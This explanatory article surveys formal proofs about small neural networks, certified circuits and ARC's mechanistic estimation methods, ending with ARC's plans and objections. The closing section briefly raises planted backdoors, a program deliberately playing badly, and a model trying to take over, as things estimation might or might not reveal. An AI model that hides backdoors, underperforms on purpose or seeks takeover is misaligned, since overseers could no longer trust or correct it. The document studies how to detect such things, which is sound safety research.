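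Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem with the attention scores, which come from a product of four matrices. In one model, they removed the strongest patterns and examined the remaining error. This error changed the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. A bound computed from the multiplied-out error table gave 10.7, and bounding the four matrices separately gave about 43. The scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7 on average. With a bound of 43, one can prove only that a number gets more attention than numbers at least seven smaller, although the actual error is too small to reverse the order of even neighbouring numbers.

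They suspect that in many networks there is no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, a better explanation wouldn't help, because the cancellation would depend on the individual values of thousands of weights.

### Modular addition and permutations

Later proofs cover transformers with ReLU neurons, which the transformers in the first proofs lacked. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that add two numbers a and b modulo 59, returning the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. Earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of the 512 neurons as waves, but checked what the neurons do only by running the model on every input.

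Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/59. Then

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when the candidate answer c equals a + b modulo 59. Each neuron contributes one rectangle under the curve. Its input weights determine the angle φ at which it evaluates the curve, and its output weights determine the rectangle's width. This requires the angles to be spread fairly evenly and the angle in the output weights to be twice the one in the input weights. Both were true of the trained weights.

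The relevant part of the curve never has a slope above 2, so the area of a narrow rectangle must be close to the area under the curve. Adding up the possible errors takes one pass over the neurons, whereas checking every case would mean running the model on all 3,481 pairs. For the model they studied most closely, the researchers proved that the error is at most 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on k, while the true error was 3% to 5%. Much of the gap arises because rectangles that overestimate the curve partly cancel neighbours that underestimate it, and the researchers know of no way to account for this without much more computation. The bound shows that the integral describes the neurons better than no description at all, but it doesn't prove that any particular answer is correct.

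Wu and colleagues used a compact proof to choose between two conflicting explanations of how networks with one hidden layer combine two permutations of five objects into one. One research team held that the network multiplies matrices that represent the permutations. The other held that each neuron responds the same way to all permutations in a class called a coset.

Wu and colleagues found more structure in the weights. In the most important case, the network represents the five objects as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and a permutation of the objects permutes these vectors. Each hidden neuron belongs to a pair of vectors. If a network followed this scheme exactly, relabelling the inputs and the candidate answer in a matching way would leave every score the same. One run would then settle all 14,400 pairs of permutations. The verifier uses this in four steps:

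1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Run it once to find the margin by which the right answer beats every other.
3. Bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference.

On 100 networks, this took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input. The bound was at least 95% for 45 networks and 0% for about half. Many of the failures had a visible cause, such as missing pairs of vectors. Among the 55 networks without a known deviation, the average bound was 91.7%.

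A verifier based on cosets gave a bound of 0% for every network. The coset account still describes individual neurons correctly, but it leaves so much else open that assuming the worst about the rest makes the bound useless. The team that proposed the account had supported it with interventions on activations. When Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network to which the account can't apply, the results still seemed to support it. A good bound is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than those interventions were, but a poorly designed verifier can give a bad bound even when the explanation is correct.

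All of these networks are tiny. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommended compact proofs as a standard for judging explanations in *Evaluating Explanations* (May 2025), but described scaling them to much larger models as an open problem. Larger models have another source of noise because they store more features than their vectors have dimensions, so the features interfere with each other.

### Circuits that match the network throughout a region

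Verifiers can also check an explanation directly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use them to find circuits. Researchers usually test a circuit on sample inputs, and a tiny change to a sample may break the match. Hadad and colleagues give three kinds of guarantee:

- **Input robustness:** the rest of the network is fixed at constant values, and the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input in a region around the samples.
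- **Patching robustness:** the inputs are the samples themselves, and the output stays within δ when the rest of the network takes any values that some input in a region would produce.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains nothing superfluous, in one of four senses.

To prove the first, they combine the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier α,β-CROWN then bounds the difference between the two outputs.

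A toy example shows how the senses of minimality differ. A network has six components, which compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. Its output is the XOR of all six, which equals x₂. A circuit is a subset of these components, and it is correct if the XOR of its components also equals x₂.

| Sense of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | components 1 to 5 |
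| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No correct circuit has fewer components | 1 |

A simple search goes through the components once and deletes each one the circuit doesn't need. It always ends at a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never breaks a correct circuit. The toy example violates this condition because component 1 works alone but not together with component 2. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the circuit must satisfy both kinds of robustness at once, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region can also come from a single input in that region.

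Finding the smallest circuit is harder. Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of components of which every correct circuit must contain at least one. No correct circuit can be smaller than the smallest selection that includes a component from every known blocking set. If that selection is itself a correct circuit, it is as small as possible.

They compared circuits found from samples with proved circuits, using image classifiers of the kind used in the verification competition. This table shows the results for input robustness, averaged over 100 circuits per dataset. The components are neurons for the digit dataset and image filters for the other datasets.

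| Dataset | Size: sampled, proved | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time: sampled, proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5, 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s, 2,971 s |
| MNIST digits | 12.6, 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s, 612 s |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 28.9, 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s, 991 s |
| TaxiNet aircraft taxiing | 5.8, 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s, 180 s |

With a few more components, every circuit was robust, but the search took thousands of times as long. For patching robustness, between 33% and 63% of the circuits from standard methods met the guarantee, and the circuits with proofs were about the same size. The method works only on networks that the verifier can handle, and it proves only that a circuit matches the network near the chosen samples. Someone must still work out what the circuit computes before it counts as an explanation.

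### Circuits that survive changes to the data

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different guarantee, which scales to much larger networks and concerns the examples a search uses to find a circuit. If replacing a few photographs of crocodiles changes the "crocodile" circuit, that circuit may reflect those particular photographs more than the concept.

Their method runs any existing search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples, each of which omits every example with probability 0.6. It keeps a component only if it can conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that the search would include this component in more than 95% of such subsets. Now suppose someone adds one example. With probability 0.6 a random subset omits it, and the search then behaves as before. The component's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, from 95% to 55%, which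 is still a majority. In general, the majority survives r insertions, deletions or replacements if

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

where p is the probability of omitting an example and τ is the required share of the votes. The values 0.6 and 0.95 allow one change. With p = 0.99 the formula allows 59, the largest number that Anani and colleagues report, but the search then sees only about 1% of the examples at a time.

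They describe the certified circuit as provably unchanged, which is too strong. If the added example always makes the search drop a component, the component keeps 60% of the votes, which is a majority but below the 95% threshold, so a new run would leave it out.

On ResNet-101, an image classifier, the certified circuits kept 34% of the components and classified 95% of the images correctly, while circuits from the ordinary search kept 70% and classified 83% correctly. In GPT-2 Small, the certified circuit for naming who receives an object kept 13% of the connections, compared with 30% for the ordinary one, and both had perfect accuracy. Each image circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On a set of unusually hard photographs, the full network scored 7% and the certified circuits 94%, which suggests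 that part of the gain comes from a bias toward the circuit's own class.

Neither guarantee can replace the other. Hadad and colleagues prove that a fixed circuit matches the network on every input in a region. Anani and colleagues show, with high confidence, that the choice of components is stable, but a stable circuit can still differ from the network on any given input.

### What AI theorem provers can change

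AI systems have become good at finding proofs, which makes it easier to search for ways around these obstacles. People devised all 102 proof strategies for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, and a machine could try far more. The proof by triples rests on one idea about weighted averages, and an AI prover might find similar ideas for other networks. It might also find structure in the networks for which Wu and colleagues proved nothing, or an efficient way to count the cancelling rectangles in modular addition.

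The network, the claim and the rules of proof determine the length of the shortest proof, so a more capable prover cannot reduce it. For ReLU networks, some true claims probably have no proof of polynomial length. Deciding whether an output stays below a limit for every input in a box is coNP-complete. If every true claim of this kind had a polynomial-length proof that a computer could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, and most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ.

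This argument concerns the worst case, and nobody knows how long the shortest proofs about trained language models are. If the noise in these models has no structure, a proof may have to include each cancellation separately. An AI prover would then find the long proof sooner, but a computer would still have to write it out and check it.

A short proof found by a machine may not explain much to people either. The bounds on attention depend on the strongest pattern in the table, but not on the observation that its size values rise almost evenly from 0 to 63. Gross and colleagues therefore don't expect an automated search for compact proofs to report that observation. For noise that no short proof can handle, they suggest estimating typical behaviour instead of guaranteeing the worst case.

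## Estimates that give up certainty

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work of Gross and colleagues, mainly aims to estimate typical behaviour. Its paper *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains why ARC considers proofs about large networks unworkable.

A proof that the structureless noise in a network is harmless would have to show that the noise contains no hidden pattern. Mathematicians can rarely prove this even for simple objects. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, though people expect it because they know of nothing that would make one digit more common than another.

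ARC wants to make this kind of reasoning precise enough for a computer. An estimate starts from the assumption that there is no structure, then adjusts for any structure that someone points out. New information can overturn such an estimate, but not a valid proof. ARC has called these estimates heuristic arguments, heuristic explanations and, more recently, mechanistic estimates.

Gabriel Wu wrote an estimate of this kind for the transformers that find the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the proof by triples but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the results are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

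### The presumption of independence

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu named the default assumption in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). Under this assumption, if we know of no connection between two quantities, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a small circuit that computes (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) on random bits. Each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so presuming they are independent gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 only if all three bits are 1. The estimate is wrong because both brackets contain x₂. Once someone points this out, we can treat x₂ separately. x₂ is 1 with probability 1/2, and each bracket is then true with probability 1/2, so the estimate becomes 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

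Presuming independence is most useful for rare events. Suppose a disaster requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the disaster has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and we would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it happen. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs. But the conditions may have a common cause that nobody has noticed. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

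### Surprise accounting

To compare explanations, ARC adds up how much luck each one leaves unexplained:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so correctly guessing a coin flip counts as one bit. The first term counts the features of the network that the explanation relies on but does not explain. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given those features.

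ARC's example is a circuit with eight input bits. Its top and bottom halves are trees of AND, OR and NOT gates that take the same input bits, and a final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit outputs 1 on all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
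| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR of two random bits is 1 three quarters of the time, so each of the 256 outputs has a surprise of log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, for a total of 106.25 bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of a 1 to about 78%. This reduces the total surprise by only about as much as the 15 bits it takes to state the pattern. The last observation is that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, since "not (a and b)" is the same as "not-a or not-b". One of the two halves is therefore always 1.

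This explanation happens to be a proof, but a good explanation doesn't have to be one. ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. For example, keeping the best of 1,024 random networks is ten bits of selection, so we should expect ten bits of surprise from luck alone. If an explanation leaves no more surprise than that, ARC considers the behaviour fully understood.

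### The matching sampling principle

ARC's more practical standard is a comparison with random sampling. Averaging the outputs on 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that for every architecture there is an estimator that does at least as well from the weights. Besides the weights, it receives an explanation of the network, which may be at most a constant factor longer than the weights. The estimator must meet three conditions:

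- Apart from a constant factor, it takes no longer than 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure.

ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it doesn't use those 100 results as evidence about the other inputs. To return 1, it needs an explanation of why the output is always 1.

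The principle as stated so far allows the explanation to simply contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC divides the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator must give the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and there are too many contexts for a short explanation to list all the answers.

The argument for the principle is that any bias that sampling can detect must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple estimate gives 50%. The cause may be that several gates share inputs, which the explanation can include. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then lists the ten bits, and the estimator tries the combinations. This second case gives little advantage over sampling, so ARC claims only that an estimator can match sampling in general.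 It expects estimators to do much better on networks with a lot of structure.

### Cumulant propagation through a ReLU layer

ARC's main algorithm follows a probability distribution through the network layer by layer, describing it by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means of the activations, second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances, and the third-order cumulant of a single activation measures how lopsided its distribution is. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve.

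The hand-set maximum network from the first section shows the steps. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. The linear map produces x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂. Their means are all 0, and their variances are 2, 1 and 1. The covariance of x₁ − x₂ with x₂ is −1.
2. A Gaussian value with mean 0 and standard deviation s has a mean of s/√(2π) ≈ 0.399s after a ReLU. The hidden neurons h₁, h₂ and h₃ therefore have means of 0.564, 0.399 and 0.399.
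3. For covariances, the algorithm replaces each ReLU with the polynomial that fits it best under the Gaussian distribution, which is called a Hermite expansion. Two terms of this expansion put the covariance of h₁ and h₂ at −0.25 + 0.056 = −0.194. The exact value is −0.191.
4. The output is h₁ + h₂ − h₃, so its mean is 0.564. This is exactly the average maximum of two such inputs. With exact covariances, the variance is 0.682.

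So far the estimate of the mean is exact, because the values entering the ReLUs are Gaussian. If a second ReLU follows, its input is the maximum of two numbers, which isn't Gaussian. If we treat that input as Gaussian, with mean 0.564 and variance 0.682, the formula gives an average output of 0.6855, while the true value is 0.6810. The input's third cumulant is about 0.077, and correcting for it lowers the estimate to 0.6815. Sampling would need about 22,000 runs for its typical error to be as small as the first estimate's error, and about 2.5 million to match the corrected estimate.

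### Wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to cumulants of any order. The networks have random Gaussian weights, n neurons in every layer and Gaussian inputs. Given the weights of one particular network, the algorithm estimates its average output over these inputs.

One run of such a network takes about n² operations, so sampling needs about n²/ε² operations for a squared error of ε². The new algorithm needs only about n/ε². The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and a target ε² of at most about 1/n². Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of about 1/nᴷ. The cumulants of order K form a table with nᴷ entries, but when K is at least 3, the algorithm can store it as a combination of smaller tables with about nᴷ⁻¹ entries.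 The guarantee covers the average error over random networks, so it doesn't bound the error on any single network.

It also depends on separately handling terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, which earlier versions of the method didn't do. A short Hermite expansion is accurate enough for covariances between different neurons because they shrink as a network gets wider, but a neuron's own variance doesn't shrink. When Wu and colleagues removed the separate handling and a related correction, the error no longer fell with width.

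The experiments used ReLU networks. At width 256 with four hidden layers, some estimates needed less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling needed for the same error. With two hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With eight, the version that tracks fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

For rare events, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, so the average output is the probability that it does. They gave the algorithm about as many operations as it takes to run the network on 5,695 random samples. With that many samples, guessing zero is better than sampling once the probability is below 1 in 5,695. For events 100 times rarer than this threshold, the algorithm's typical error was still under 30% of the probability. It beat every other method they tried until the events were nearly 10,000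 times rarer.

This matters for safety because ordinary training may never sample a rare disaster and so can't teach a network to avoid it. The new estimates are differentiable, so gradient descent can train on them directly. Wu and colleagues trained a small network this way to imitate a random one. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

The algorithms use fewer operations than sampling, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that they are often slower on actual hardware, because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise them. More fundamentally, the compute they need and their error grow faster with depth than they do for sampling, and the method relies on random weights.

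### The estimation contest

In late May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these algorithms. Contestants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and have a fixed budget of operations. They may use any method, including sampling, although ARC said it strongly expected the best algorithms not to sample.

In the first main phase, by contrast, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and sampling methods did best. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, third-order cumulants improved accuracy 46-fold at depth 4 but only 1.3-fold at depth 32. An error in the estimated mean hardly shrinks from one layer to the next, so errors add up over all 32. Several teams found that cumulants worked better as an aid to sampling than as a replacement for it.

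For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant methods more competitive, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. At this size, the published algorithm for third-order cumulants would have used 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes a version that needs less computation and was in about tenth place on the public leaderboard in September. Its score, which multiplies the squared error by the share of the budget used, was about 200 times better than that of plain sampling.

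Part of that gain came from approximating fourth-order cumulants, which took too much computation to track in full. 504aldo found that much of the missing information could be reconstructed from the covariances using one number per layer, which halved the error. The numbers were fitted to eight example networks, and nobody has explained why the method works. The AI model Claude wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction. Submissions closed on 17 October, and the final ranking depends on a fresh set of networks.

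The contest confirms that estimates from the weights can do much better than sampling on random networks that are wide enough for their depth, but sampling still does better on deep, narrow ones.

### AlgZoo

Trained networks are much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. In the family that ARC has studied longest, a recurrent ReLU network reads a list of numbers and must give the position of the second-largest.

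The smallest of these has ten parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it must find the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a hand-made version that is always right:

after x₀: h₁ = ReLU(x₀), h₂ = ReLU(−x₀)
after x₁: h₁′ = ReLU(x₁ − h₁ + h₂), h₂′ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − x₁)
score for position 0 = h₁′ − h₂′
score for position 1 = h₂′ − h₁′

Since h₁ − h₂ = x₀, the second line gives ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for position 0 is therefore x₁ − x₀, which is positive exactly when x₀ is the smaller number. On the input 3, 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks position 0.

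After a rescaling that doesn't change its answers, the trained network's weights have the same signs but not exactly the same sizes. The network's two scores differ by a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and constant within each of six wedges of the plane. In four wedges, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to prove that the answer is right. The line x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two, where a₀ and a₁ would have to be equal for perfect accuracy, but they differ by about one part in 2,048.

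This tilts the network's dividing line by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The wrong answers lie in two slivers, one at each end of the line, which together cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π. So the estimated error rate is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to give an equally accurate estimate.

ARC counts 14 bits of surprise for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the four wedges, and 22 for the two near-equalities. These total 40 bits, and training plausibly applied about that much selection, so ARC considers this network fully understood.

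Checking every wedge stops working for longer lists because the number of wedges grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and its estimate roughly matches the one from sampling.

The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Two of its neurons, call them p and q, approximately follow

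p′ = ReLU(p + q), q′ = ReLU(x − p − q)

The sum of p and q is the largest number so far, or 0 if all have been negative. For example, after 2 and 5, p is 2 and q is 3. If the next number is 3, p becomes 5 and q becomes 0. Three more neurons each subtract the latest number from a maximum. One uses the maximum of all the numbers so far, and the other two leave out one earlier number, which helps to find the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time.

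But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network are densely connected, and ARC has not worked out what they do. It also hasn't accounted for the errors in its approximate descriptions of the first five. ARC therefore has a partial explanation of the network but can't use it to estimate the accuracy as well as sampling does. It says that finding such an estimate would be a major breakthrough.

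A commenter on an ARC announcement later in 2026 reported computing this network's accuracy exactly from the weights, but the code is private. The result matches a sampled accuracy to all six published digits, which would be unlikely unless the calculation used the same samples.

### Objections and ARC's plans

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their activations are nearly Gaussian. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and there are far too many high-order cumulants to track them all. ARC proposes to give the estimator "advice" about which ones matter and to update this advice with every training step. It compares the plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and the update is the inductive step. ARC doesn't yet have an algorithm for the update.

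A stronger version of the matching sampling principle also limits the time needed to find the structure, which might otherwise be far longer than the training time. Under this version, every training algorithm has a corresponding explaining algorithm that takes at most a constant factor longer and builds up the explanation during training. This should be easier than explaining a finished network, where the search would have to start from nothing. The worst-case hardness results don't settle whether such explaining algorithms exist, because these algorithms can also use the record of how training produced the weights.

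The advice could be a short description of the weights, on the assumption that any structure in a network makes its weights compressible. ARC concedes that this doesn't quite work. A network might first apply a cryptographic one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, to its own weights. The important pattern may then appear only in the result, and the advice would need to describe that result instead.

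Someone could also search for weights with an unusual average output, or plant a backdoor. ARC replies that an explaining algorithm that monitors the search can record what the search found, even if the estimator cannot check the record. This requires access to the whole training process, so it doesn't help someone who receives only the finished weights from a developer they don't trust.

A third difficulty is that no formula describes the distribution of real inputs such as photographs or conversations. ARC suggests putting a generative model in front of the network to turn random noise into realistic inputs. The estimate then depends on how realistic those inputs are, and producing it requires explaining a second trained network. Wu and colleagues list input distributions known only through examples as an open problem.

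Even a perfect estimator only estimates the quantity someone chooses. A reader of the announcement objected that nothing in a network's weights determines which outcomes count as aligned with human wishes. Another reader asked how ARC's method would reveal that a chess program had decided not to play well. ARC's side answered that the estimator would give a lower chance of winning but would never show that the program wasn't trying. Similarly, it would never show that a model "is trying to take over", but it might show a jump in the probability that an investigation would find something badly wrong. The explanation behind that probability could be as large as the network and just as unreadable, which is why ARC doesn't describe its work as interpretability.

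In the announcement, *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano explains his return as executive director and describes two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely to hold. He gives less than even odds to the second, that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He still considers the work worthwhile as a backup in case other safety methods fail. If the approach doesn't work, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC is hiring an engineer to automate as much of its research as possible.
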